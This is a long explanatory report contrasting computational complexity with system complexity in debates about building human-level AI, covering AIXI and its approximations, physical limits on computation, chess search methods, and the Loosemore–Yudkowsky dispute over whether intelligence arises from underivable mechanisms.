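# Computational complexity and system complexity in arguments about human-level AI

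## Two meanings of complexity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. People have long argued about whether anyone can build one, and by what method. The word "complexity" appears on several sides of this argument, with two largely unrelated meanings.

In computer science, the computational complexity of an algorithm is how the time or memory it needs grows with the size of its input. An AI design can be entirely correct and still be useless because running it would take a computer the size of a galaxy. Researchers who study ant colonies, economies and brains use "complexity" for something else, which this report calls system complexity. A system has it when its behaviour as a whole is orderly but nobody can derive that order by analysis from the rules its parts follow. An AI design with this problem may run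 on ordinary hardware. Its builders assemble parts that seem sensible but get a machine that is not intelligent, and they cannot find the reason by inspecting the parts or solve the problem by adding hardware.

Computational complexity and system complexity share a word only by accident. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns readers early in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* not to confuse his field, computational complexity, with the "other" complexity theory, which studies systems such as cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules).

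### The cost of computing

Aaronson describes the central question of his field roughly as how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow as its size, n, grows. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. A program that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, since each added choice doubles the number of combinations. The table gives running times for three growth rates on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

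| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 billionths of a second | 50 billionths of a second | 100 billionths of a second |
| n² | 100 billionths of a second | 2.5 millionths of a second | 10 millionths of a second |
| 2ⁿ | 1 millionth of a second | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, all three programs finish too quickly for a person to notice any difference. At n = 100, two of them still finish almost instantly, but the third would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Because of gaps this large, theorists call polynomial growth (n raised to some fixed power) efficient and exponential growth inefficient.

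The line is a rule of thumb. Aaronson himself points out that an algorithm needing 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far faster in practice than one needing n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, although the first is exponential and the second polynomial. Growth rates also leave out constant factors, and these can be enormous. The blog post *Galactic Algorithms* collects methods that look excellent in theory and that hardly anyone runs, such as the fast way of multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found. (That is a narrower idea than the galaxy-sized computer above, which is just an illustration of an unaffordable algorithm: picture all the matter of a galaxy computing at the physical limit for the age of the universe.)

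Two further cautions matter for AI. The first is that theorists usually measure complexity by the worst case. The entry on computational complexity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Tetris. Researchers translated hard logic problems into sequences of falling blocks to prove that certain questions about the game are very hard in the worst case. Nobody meets such sequences in play, so the proof is almost no guide to how hard it is to play ordinary Tetris well. The second caution is that much of the hardness is conjecture. For a large family of problems, including some basic ones in logic and probabilistic reasoning, every known general method becomes impractical as the problem grows. Most theorists believe that no efficient method exists, but nobody has proved it.

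A proof that a general problem is hard does not by itself show that a machine cannot handle the cases people handle. Critics sometimes use computational complexity to argue that AI will stay weak. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this argument needs many doubtful premises and leaves out constant factors, extra resources and the large practical returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

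### Order that is not in the rules

The standard small example of system complexity is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Martin Gardner described in *Scientific American* in 1970. The board is an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step all the cells change together, by two rules:

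- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

A person chooses which cells are live at the start, and these rules alone determine every later step. Here is a start with five live cells and the four steps that follow, with live cells marked #.

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
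. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. One is just above the left end of the row of three, and the other is just below its middle. Each later step also has two deaths and two births. At step 4 the original shape, which players call a glider, is back, one square lower and one square to the right. On an otherwise empty board, it will keep travelling along that diagonal forever.

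Yet no cell has moved. Only one of the five cells live at step 4 was also live at the start, and it died at step 3 before it became live again. The two rules determine what happens to a single cell, given its eight neighbours, and contain nothing about shape, direction or motion. Such a rule is a local mechanism. The travelling shape is global behaviour, which is visible only across many cells and several steps.

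Once someone has drawn the glider's five cells, anyone can work out by hand from the rules that the shape travels, as the last two paragraphs did. The hard part is finding the shape. A person who had read the rules but never seen a board run would have no obvious way to list the regular forms that appear (gliders, blocks that sit still, "glider guns" that send out one glider after another) except to try many boards and watch. Richard Loosemore, the writer who did most to bring this kind of complexity into arguments about AGI, made this point about Life in a mailing-list post, *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005). He asked for a set of equations that would take the rules of the game and produce descriptions of all its regular forms, and he asserted that no such function exists. Much of the dispute is about how far he was right.

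Loosemore's general description went beyond Life to systems of many similar, fairly simple elements that exchange messages, adapt and are influenced somewhat from outside. Most systems of this type, he wrote, behave chaotically, and some lock into one state. A few interesting ones show large-scale order that does not seem to be derivable from the elements' rules by any analytic mathematics. He later called this gap the global-local disconnect. The entry on complex dynamical systems in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science expresses much the same idea in milder words: parts that interact only locally produce patterns that are not encoded in any of them, just as an ant colony's routes are not in the head of any ant.

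In 2005, Loosemore wrote that a complex system's global regularities "do not appear to be derivable" from its local rules. His later book chapter, *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, makes the stronger claim that the system's behaviour "cannot be analytically explained" by the mechanism beneath it. The stronger claim is the usual definition of system complexity, but it is much harder to establish for any real system, because the failure so far to find a derivation is only weak evidence that none exists.

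### What a faster computer would buy

Suppose someone buys a computer that is a thousand times faster. In the same time, the program that needs n steps can now solve problems a thousand times larger, and the one that needs n² steps can solve problems about 32 times larger. For the program that needs 2ⁿ steps, n can go up by only about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The job that took 13 days at n = 50 now takes 19 minutes, but 13 days of work only reaches n = 60, and the job at n = 100 still takes 40 billion years. The gain is small, but anyone can calculate it before buying the machine. If it is too small, the known remedies are to look for a cleverer algorithm or settle for an approximate answer.

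A computer a thousand times faster can run the Game of Life for a thousand times as many steps, or run a thousand boards in the time one used to take. This helps a lot with finding out what a particular board looks like after a million steps. But it doesn't help someone work out, before running anything, which rules would produce a desired pattern, except by letting them test guesses faster. Similarly, if a team's well-chosen components don't add up to an intelligent system, a faster computer only lets the team see the failure sooner.

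Faster guessing can help a lot, and it connects the two kinds of complexity. A team that cannot deduce the right mechanisms could search for them instead, and the amount of computation the search needs then becomes a problem. In 2008, Loosemore warned that a blind search for missing mechanisms of mind could take a computer the size of a planet. He still saw the obstacle as the lack of a derivation, which would make such a search necessary.

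### Kolmogorov complexity, chaos and complicatedness

People often confuse both kinds of complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. Kolmogorov complexity differs from computational complexity because, as Aaronson notes, it disregards the time and memory that the program uses. A program that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of a hundred choices can be a few lines long, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it would still be running after the stars had burned out. Kolmogorov complexity also differs from system complexity. However intricate a Life board is after a million steps, a program can reproduce it from the two rules, the starting cells and the number of steps. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity but no large-scale order.

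The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Loosemore's main opponent in 2005, emphasized the difference in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that a whole universe has lower Kolmogorov complexity than one planet in it. The laws of physics might fit into about 500 bits and would generate the whole universe, whereas a description of Earth alone must also specify where Earth is in that universe. He also complained that "complexity" sounds impressive enough to pass for an explanation of anything one does not understand. That complaint applies to system complexity too, since calling the mind complex in this sense rules out one kind of explanation without explaining how the mind works.

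Chaos is sensitivity to starting conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with the logistic map, a formula that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and produces the next by multiplying x by (1 − x) and by a constant r. With r at 2.9, the values settle on a single number. With r at 3.1, they end up alternating between two. With r at 3.7, the map is chaotic, and two runs that start from 0.5 and 0.5001 stay close for a while and then diverge completely. Since nobody can measure a real starting point exactly, long-range forecasts of a chaotic system fail. A glider is nearly the opposite, because its start is known exactly and its path stays regular forever. The surprise is that the rules produce a glider at all. Chaos also doesn't require many interacting parts, since the logistic map has only one variable.

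Confusing complexity with chaos theory is understandable, because complexity researchers say that the interesting systems lie at the "edge of chaos", between disorder and frozen order. This confusion prompted Loosemore's post. Yudkowsky had asked him for a single useful technical result from chaos theory, and Loosemore answered that chaos theory "has no relevance to AI" and had never been his subject.

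A system is merely complicated if it has a great many parts. An airliner has millions, but its engineers can calculate the lift of the wings and the load on each spar before the first flight because they know how the parts contribute to the whole. The Game of Life has only two rules, yet its overall behavior can't be calculated this way. Loosemore capitalized "Complex" to distinguish this property from complicatedness.

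### The dispute and the people in it

Loosemore, who published on the methods of AI research and on cognitive psychology, posted *The Relevance of Complex Systems* to SL4, an email list about advanced AI, on 7 September 2005. He republished it in August 2006 in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), where he added two qualifications that his critics tended to overlook. He said there were strong signs, but not proof, that a complete AGI of the type Yudkowsky favoured must be complex. He also thought that AGI was possible and that other approaches would achieve it.

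"Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology" followed in 2007, in the proceedings of a workshop on AGI held the year before. In 2008 Loosemore took the argument, by then called the "complex systems problem", to a blog and to a second email list, devoted to AGI. He argued that if intelligence has system complexity, the usual way of designing AI will fail without the cause being apparent. The *Manifesto* applied the same reasoning to the study of the human mind. Loosemore listed it as a 2011 publication in a later forum comment, but the publisher, Springer, dates the volume 2013.

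Ben Goertzel, one of the two editors of the 2007 proceedings, was then developing his own AGI designs, Novamente and OpenCog. His book *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel 1997) presented a theory of mind drawn from the science of complex systems. It was the fourth book in which he had worked on the theory. He and Loosemore therefore agreed on a good deal, but they disagreed about whether engineers could control a complex system.

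*How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* (Keenan 2008) introduces Yudkowsky as an AI researcher who wrote at the blog Overcoming Bias. He aimed to build what he called Friendly AI, an AI that its makers could rely on to be safe. In 2005 he told Loosemore that he had therefore given up blind exploration and meant to understand exactly what he was building before he built it. This gave him a stake in their dispute, since Loosemore held that nobody could give an absolute guarantee about a complex system. Yudkowsky's standard for intelligence was Bayesian, based on the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence. When Loosemore objected that real minds might work by quite different mechanisms, Yudkowsky offered to take any three subtleties of real-world intelligence and describe how AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, would handle them "given infinite computing power". Loosemore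 had asked what mechanism produces intelligence, but the reply described an ideal agent and set aside how much computation it would need.

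## The view that an unaffordable ideal can be approximated

The case for taking a method seriously even though it needs infinite computing power starts from an observation by Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who defined AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observed that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define winning exactly and a program could try every sequence of moves. Driving a car would still not be trivial, because nobody has defined good driving precisely enough to tell the machine what to compute.

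On this view, AI research has two jobs, which are to define exactly what an intelligent system should compute and to find a way to compute it efficiently, or at least approximate it. A correct definition finishes the first job even if no existing machine could run it, and makes the second a problem of computational complexity. Programmers have a long record of reducing the computation that methods require.

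### AIXI, term by term

AIXI is an agent that acts in rounds. In each round it sends an action to its environment and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. It has a lifetime of m rounds and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In round k it chooses its action by this formula:

```
arg max   Σ    max    Σ     ...   max   Σ   (rₖ + ... + rₘ)   Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
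  aₖ      eₖ   aₖ₊₁  eₖ₊₁         aₘ    eₘ                    q
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions as input, reproduces all the percepts so far and then produces the possible future percepts eₖ to eₘ. Each of these programs is a hypothesis about how the world works. Its weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)), halves with every extra bit, so short programs count for much more than long ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in the 1960s as a way to predict any sequence, and it amounts to a numerical version of Occam's razor.

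The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. Each "max" stands for the agent's best choice of action in a later round, and each sum over e averages over what the environment might send back. The two alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. The "arg max" at the front picks the present action that makes the resulting value largest.

Suppose only one round remains and two programs fit everything seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, turning left earns 1 and turning right earns nothing, while under the longer one, turning left earns nothing and turning right earns 5. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for left and 5/9 for right, so AIXI turns left. If turning right earned 10 instead of 5 under the longer program,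 AIXI would turn right. With many rounds to go, the same arithmetic makes the agent explore, because finding out which program is true raises the reward it can expect afterwards.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but it is optimal only on average. His own paper gives an example of two worlds in which the first action leads either to reward forever or to none forever, and the right action in one world is wrong in the other. No agent that starts out ignorant of which world it is in can do well in both. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, states that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, given Solomonoff's weights.

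Much therefore depends on the weights, which depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a bad case that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed. Their "dogmatic" weights give the agent a strong initial belief that the environment will withhold all reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. The agent may then never depart from the routine, and so never learn that the belief is false. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that a suitable choice of language can make any agent optimal by the measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg built on AIXI. The usual defence is that any language can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths differ by at most a constant. This works well enough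 for prediction, but the dogmatic case shows that it can fail for an agent, which has to act to get its evidence. AIXI is precisely defined, but calling it "correct" is generous because its good behaviour depends on someone choosing a sensible language.

Nobody can run the formula, even on a faster machine, because the sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will finish. This is the halting problem, which the forum post *i dream of aixi* gives as the reason AIXI is not computable. A computer can approach the sum from below by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight when it produces the percept, but nobody can tell in general how much is still missing. So the infinite computing power in Yudkowsky's offer has to mean a machine that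 completes infinitely many steps, which no amount of ordinary hardware can do.

### AIXItl and a galaxy of hardware

Hutter's remedy was AIXItl, a version that a computer could in principle run. It considers only agent programs of at most l bits and allows each at most t steps per round. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. A program could be selected because its estimate was inflated, so AIXItl first searches through formal proofs and admits only programs that provably never overestimate. In each round it runs the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

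There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each round takes about t × 2ˡ steps. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, by his ordering of agents, as any other agent within the same limits that passes the proof test. His earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, applies this to chess, concluding that AIXItl would outdo any brute-force chess program that takes time t, but would take 2ˡ times as long.

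People on the AGI email list disagreed about how much of a problem this was. In the posts collected on Hutter's website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one contributor described AIXItl as trying every possible program before settling on the best, and doubted that it was a good way to create an AGI. Another thought the exponent could be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon, but gave no figure.

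Physics limits the exponent. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum number of elementary operations that a given mass could perform per second. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass counts as energy (E = mc²), the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for each kilogram, and multiplying this by a computer's mass and running time gives the limit on its total operations.

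| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Operations per second for each kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Mass of a galaxy of 10¹² suns | 2 × 10⁴² kg |
| Age of the universe, 13.8 billion years | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds |
| Total operations | about 4.7 × 10¹¹⁰, or roughly 2³⁶⁸ |

A string of 46 bytes has 368 bits, so there are 2³⁶⁸ such strings. The galaxy-sized computer could therefore perform only one operation for each program of about 46 bytes. If it ran every program for a trillion steps (about 2⁴⁰), the limit would drop to 41 bytes, and the whole computation would select only one action for the agent. By comparison, David Horne's famously short chess program for the Sinclair ZX81 took 672 bytes and left out castling.

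The inputs are rough, but even large errors in them barely change the answer, because doubling the number of operations adds only one bit to the length. Estimates of the Milky Way's mass vary severalfold, most of that mass is dark matter, and no one knows how to build a computer that turns its whole mass into energy for computing. Still, an input that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would shift the answer by little more than a byte, and using a trillion galaxies instead of one would add five bytes. The calculation also weakens the defence that changing the programming language only adds a constant. An interpreter for a practical language usually takes far more than 46 bytes, so at any length that a physical machine could search exhaustively, the choice of language would almost entirely determine the result.

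### How chess programs avoided the full search

Chess also has a correct algorithm that takes too much computation to run. A program lists every way the game could continue, marks the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, based on about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and a game of forty pairs. The galaxy-sized computer could perform 4.7 × 10¹¹⁰ operations, which is too few by a factor of about two billion.

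But many of these lines pass through the same positions in a different order. There are only about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a program that recognised repeats would need to evaluate each one only once. Ignoring memory, one kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit could process 10⁴⁴ positions in under a millionth of a second, whereas searching every line separately would take more than a galaxy's mass.

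Programmers found other ways to shorten the search. Suppose a program has found a move for White that leads to an even game. It then looks at a second move and finds that Black can reply by winning White's queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because White already has something better. This rule is called alpha-beta pruning. With 35 moves available in each position, a full search eight moves deep looks at about 2.3 trillion final positions. With the moves in the best order, alpha-beta pruning looks at about 3 million and returns exactly the same answer.

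Eight moves ahead is still far from the end of the game, so chess programs stop searching early and estimate who is winning, at first by rules such as counting the pieces. These estimates are inexact but work well enough. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, that is roughly 10¹² positions in a game of forty moves, or one in 10³² of all possible positions.

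Chess is the best example in favor of this view. A full search of the game is infeasible, yet it defines what chess programs approximate, and even a crude count of pieces makes sense as a guess at the value that search would return. But the definition didn't supply the methods that reduced the computation, and people had to discover each of them. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every field beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the gains come from better ways to search: good initial assumptions, rules of thumb, and learned estimates that replace looking further ahead. Chess also has fixed rules that fit on a page, while AIXI has to cope with any computable world.

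### What worst-case hardness rules out

The travelling salesman problem, like Tetris, has worst cases that are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and no known exact method stays fast for every map. Gwern reports that people have nevertheless solved maps of up to 85,900 cities. The number of possible routes through that many cities has more than 386,000 digits, which is too many routes to check one by one. For a world map of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had found a tour within 0.0474% of the best possible length by 2007. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company doesn't need that much precision.

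Gwern's other workarounds include changing the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines painted on the floor. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI. Its author expects some codes to stay unbreakable even for a superintelligence, but doubts that this would hold such a system back, because it could usually achieve its goals another way. Commenters were less sure. One suggested that intelligence comes down to trial-and-error search, and that combinatorial explosion might therefore set a soft limit on it. Another argued that approximations introduce errors that accumulate over a long plan.

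The post's claim is too strong, and an example from Hutter shows where it fails. Only one of N possible outputs earns a reward, and no pattern shows which one, so even the best algorithm may fail N − 1 times before finding it. A thief faces the same problem at a well-made combination lock. If the combination is 46 bytes long, trying every possibility would take the age of the universe, even using the whole galaxy. AIXItl's guarantee covers worlds like this along with all the others, which is part of why it needs so much computation. Hutter expected that removing the factor 2ˡ without giving up universality would be very difficult.

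An affordable approximation must therefore give up some of the universality. It has to do well in worlds with the kind of regularity that ours has, and badly, or at least slowly, in some of the rest. That is a reasonable price, since nobody needs an AI that opens perfect locks by guessing. So hardness in the worst case doesn't bar practical AI, though the formula also doesn't indicate which worlds to give up. (Some theorists have tried to prove that producing a human-like AI by learning from data is itself intractable, which is a claim about finding the right program and not about the cost of running an ideal one.)

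### Epicycles and ellipses

Yudkowsky and Loosemore argued about whether an ideal of this kind tells anyone how to build a mind. Loosemore had complained that Bayesians think intelligence involves only Bayesian inference. Yudkowsky denied this and wrote that he used Bayesian inference and expected utility to measure the power of an intelligence. He compared this to knowing how to measure aerodynamic lift, which is different from knowing how to build an airplane, and argued that being able to measure success is not enough to succeed but helps a lot.

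Loosemore had also compared Bayesians with the followers of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who described the planets as moving on small circles, called epicycles, which moved along larger circles. He thought both groups mistook a formalism that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it, and that both could go on adding refinements for centuries. Yudkowsky replied to this comparison with his offer about AIXI and the three subtleties.

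The offer is sound as a claim about scope, because AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment and so cover any subtlety that affects reward in one. Loosemore had said that Bayesian programs get their symbols from the programmer, and that connecting symbols to things in the world takes more intelligence than the reasoning does. In the same message as the offer, Yudkowsky answered with the small example that AIXI can learn to walk across a room. It can in the idealised setting, because it starts with no hand-made symbols and considers every program that could be generating its input. The offer is weak because it would have been just as safe to make whatever subtlety Loosemore had named.

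Loosemore attacked this weakness on 7 September 2005. He replied that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer, promising to reproduce any motion in the sky with an infinite number of epicycles, and would still have been wrong about what moves the planets. Enough circles upon circles can indeed trace practically any closed path, so the fact that epicycles fit a planet's path is hardly evidence that the planet moves by epicycles. In the same way, AIXI's ability to cope with everything is no evidence that minds work by Bayesian inference. The comparison is a much weaker objection to the use that Yudkowsky had described, because lift can be measured without assuming anything about what is inside the wing. It also leaves out a difference between the two formalisms, which is that Solomonoff's weights favour short programs. An agent like AIXI, shown the planets' positions, would prefer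 an ellipse to a heap of circles if the ellipse took fewer bits.

In his next message, Yudkowsky complained that Loosemore still had not named a subtlety, then revised the analogy. He argued that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, regardless of how much computation they take. The right comparison, he said, was a world in which planets move in ellipses but ellipses take too much computation to use, so astronomers have to use epicycles. Those astronomers would badly need to know about the ellipses in order to design fast epicycle programs and find good approximations. They should not come to believe, after months at the screen, that the planets really move in epicycles.

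This is the most persuasive short statement of the approximators' view. It separates whether a model is true from how much computation it needs, so the fact that nobody can run AIXI is no longer a reason to reject it. The reply has two gaps. First, it assumes that the planets move in ellipses, but whether AIXI is the right model of intelligence was the point in dispute. Second, the astronomers in the story could, with great effort, compute a few points of an ellipse and see how far off their epicycles were, whereas nobody can compute what AIXI would do in any realistic situation. Researchers can tell which of two approximations earns more reward, but not how far either is from the ideal.

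Loosemore (2005), in *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, replied on 8 September that Yudkowsky had missed the argument. He had never claimed that there were situations an infinitely large Bayesian machine could not handle, and naming one would have been like Copernicus quarrelling over the details of Mercury's orbit. Copernicus, he pointed out, offered a simpler picture than Ptolemy, but explained no observation that Ptolemy could not and needed epicycles of his own. Loosemore objected to the whole approach of trying to get Bayesian behaviour from a system by putting Bayesian rules in its parts. He knew of no complex system whose global behaviour resembled its local mechanisms in that way, and he thought one would be a freak case. He challenged anyone who disagreed to show him a working system, on a real computer, that formed new concepts from its own experience.

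Loosemore conceded everything that Yudkowsky's offer strictly claimed and moved the argument to computationally feasible machines, which are the ones that matter to a builder. But he also attributed to Yudkowsky a plan to use the ideal as a design, which Yudkowsky had rejected in his remark about lift, and he referred to a "massive body of evidence" about complex systems without presenting any of it. The four messages do not undermine AIXI as a definition, but they could not settle whether that definition helps anyone find a feasible design. Later attempts to approximate AIXI are better evidence on that question.

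### Approximations of AIXI since 2011

In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to scale the formula down by replacing its two impractical parts. Their agent used context tree weighting instead of considering all programs. This fast method predicts the next bit of input from the most recent ones and averages over many ways of doing so. The agent also sampled possible futures at random, focusing on the promising ones, instead of working through them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

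So one can start from AIXI's formula, replace parts of it with ones that need less computation, and get a program that learns. But the substitutes also limit the program. A predictor that relies on recent input has trouble connecting events that are far apart, and a search that has to try every action at least once makes no progress when there are millions of actions. In theory, AIXI covers environments far more complex than noughts and crosses.

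Newer work mostly tries to replace the search with learning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses a variant called Self-AIXI, which keeps a weighted collection of policies (rules for acting) instead of planning exhaustively. It gives more weight to policies that better predict the agent's own actions, and improves its estimates of each action's value as it acts. Self-AIXI is still theoretical, and its collection of policies is as idealised as AIXI's collection of programs. AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself or other agents like it, because it is not computable and so is not among its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is part of an effort to fix this.

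Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. Practical algorithms that scale have not yet been found. They compare the situation to thermodynamics, where knowing the theory does not immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine. Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison in 2005 with the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. Loosemore had rejected Yudkowsky's comparison, arguing that Carnot's theory covers only the parts of thermodynamics that are not complex.

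The same DeepMind report also argues, more hopefully, that most of the difficulty in AIXI can in principle be moved into its predictor. Developers train large language models to give a high probability to whatever comes next in the text. A big enough network, trained this way on the output of many different programs, would come close to the weighted mixture of programs that AIXI uses. On this reading, training on internet text is already a limited approximation of Solomonoff's ideal, and the remaining step is to add planning. The report calls such arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and acknowledges that modern AI has arguably not been driven mainly by this theory. That acknowledgement carries some weight because Hutter and Legg are both among the report's authors.

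If that reading is right, the approximators were right that a good approximation was possible, but wrong, or at least early, about how people would find one. The researchers who built the large networks did not derive them from AIXI's formula. Engineers who think complex systems are manageable make a related point when they say that people can have a specification without knowing how to approximate it. The history of engines is a partial parallel. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published his theory in 1824. Rudolf Diesel later used that theory as the starting point for a better engine, but had to depart from Carnot's ideal cycle to make it run.

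## The view that intelligence depends on mechanisms no one could deduce

A builder approximates an ideal by starting from the desired behaviour and looking for computationally feasible mechanisms that come close to it. Loosemore doubted that anyone could do this for a mind, even with plenty of computing power. In the epicycles exchange, he had mainly complained that Bayesians confused a description of intelligence with its mechanism. In later papers and posts, he argued that some of the mechanisms a mind needs may look so unlike anything the mind does that nobody would think of them.

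### The complex systems problem

Loosemore set out the argument in his 2007 paper, in Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), and went on restating it on email lists and blogs. Put together, its steps are these:

1. When the parts of a system interact in tangled and nonlinear ways, the whole usually shows some regular behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules of the parts.
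2. Every proposal for a full AGI contains parts of this kind, once its designer includes the mechanisms by which the system learns and develops.
3. A full AGI will therefore very probably show some behaviour that nobody can derive from its parts.
4. AI researchers usually reason back from the behaviour they want to mechanisms that ought to produce it, build a version that works in narrow circumstances, and then extend and adjust it.
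5. If nobody can derive the behaviour from the mechanisms, nobody can reason back from the behaviour to the mechanisms either.
6. The usual method may therefore never produce human-level intelligence, however long people work at it.

"Nonlinear" means that effects are not in proportion to their causes, so doubling a cause may change nothing or may change the whole system. Loosemore used "tangled" to mean that the parts depend on one another in ways that nobody can write down as equations a mathematician would expect to solve.

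The claim about tangled parts rests on observation. Loosemore imagined surveying all the systems that people have called complex, and expected to find that their parts work in similar ways, whatever the systems do as wholes. He admitted that this similarity was very hard to define. In 2005 he had also argued from the state of mathematics. Mathematicians can exactly solve only a tiny fraction of the problems they can write down, and he sided with those who think that many of the rest are impossible to solve, not just difficult. That is fair for exact solutions, but engineers usually need much less, such as a formula that is accurate to within a few percent.

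The claim about AGI designs depends on learning. A program's parts can be orderly if a programmer types in every concept and fact. But a full AGI has to form its own concepts and connect them to things in the world, and Loosemore expected complexity to enter there, where the parts adapt most. He wrote that whenever people had put such mechanisms into a system, it had become chaotic, dead or complex. A designer could miss this for a long time, because a few well-structured pieces of knowledge would keep an early version running until it gradually stopped working. Loosemore compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where any small patch looks fine and the tiles stop fitting only as the patch grows. He later said that most AGI researchers, including Goertzel, readily agreed that their designs had such mechanisms.

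The argument is weaker where it moves from the claim that a mind has some complexity to the claim that its intelligence depends on that complexity. A system may have behaviour that nobody can derive but that makes no difference to its purpose. Nobody can work out every swirl of burning gas in a car engine, but engineers can still estimate the engine's power before they build it. Loosemore needed intelligence to be among the things about a mind that nobody can derive. He had no proof of this and thought none was possible even in principle, because a proof would need the kind of derivation that complexity rules out.

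Loosemore also had to explain why being unable to deduce behaviour from rules should trouble a designer, who starts with the desired behaviour and looks for rules that produce it. In October 2007 he used Newton as his example. Astronomers already knew that the planets move in ellipses. Newton guessed that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, then proved that this law produces ellipses. Loosemore argued that the guess was possible only because such a short proof existed. If the orbits had instead had some bizarre shape that came from exchanges among five million species of particles, and that could be learned only by simulating them all, Newton would have had no way to come up with a law to test. Loosemore then asked whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted to see in the Game of Life and worked out the rules from them, a question he called the heart of the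 matter.

The example explains why deduction fails in both directions, but not how well a designer could do by guessing rules, running them and keeping the better ones. Loosemore later argued against this trial-and-error approach, using his example of a mind.

### Four warning features

In April 2008 Loosemore tried to tell people what to look for in a mechanism. He listed four features on his blog, each with a question:

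- Memory: does the mechanism use stored information about what it was doing earlier, whether fifteen minutes or a million years ago, when it decides what to do now?
- Development: does it adapt, or change its character over time?
- Identity: does the result of an interaction depend on which particular individuals are involved, and not only on their type?
- Nonlinearity: are the functions that describe its behaviour deeply nonlinear?

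"These four characteristics are enough," he wrote. He challenged readers to find a natural or engineered system that anyone understands and whose components interact in all four ways, and predicted that they would find none. He added that no engineer had ever tried to make an artificial system of this kind produce an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

Planets have only one of the four features on the list, a nonlinear law of interaction (gravity), and astronomers understand them well. Planets have no memory in this sense and do not adapt, and gravity acts the same way on any two bodies of the same mass. A national economy has all four features. People remember past prices, change their habits and deal differently with friends than with strangers, and a small rise in fear can cause a bank run.

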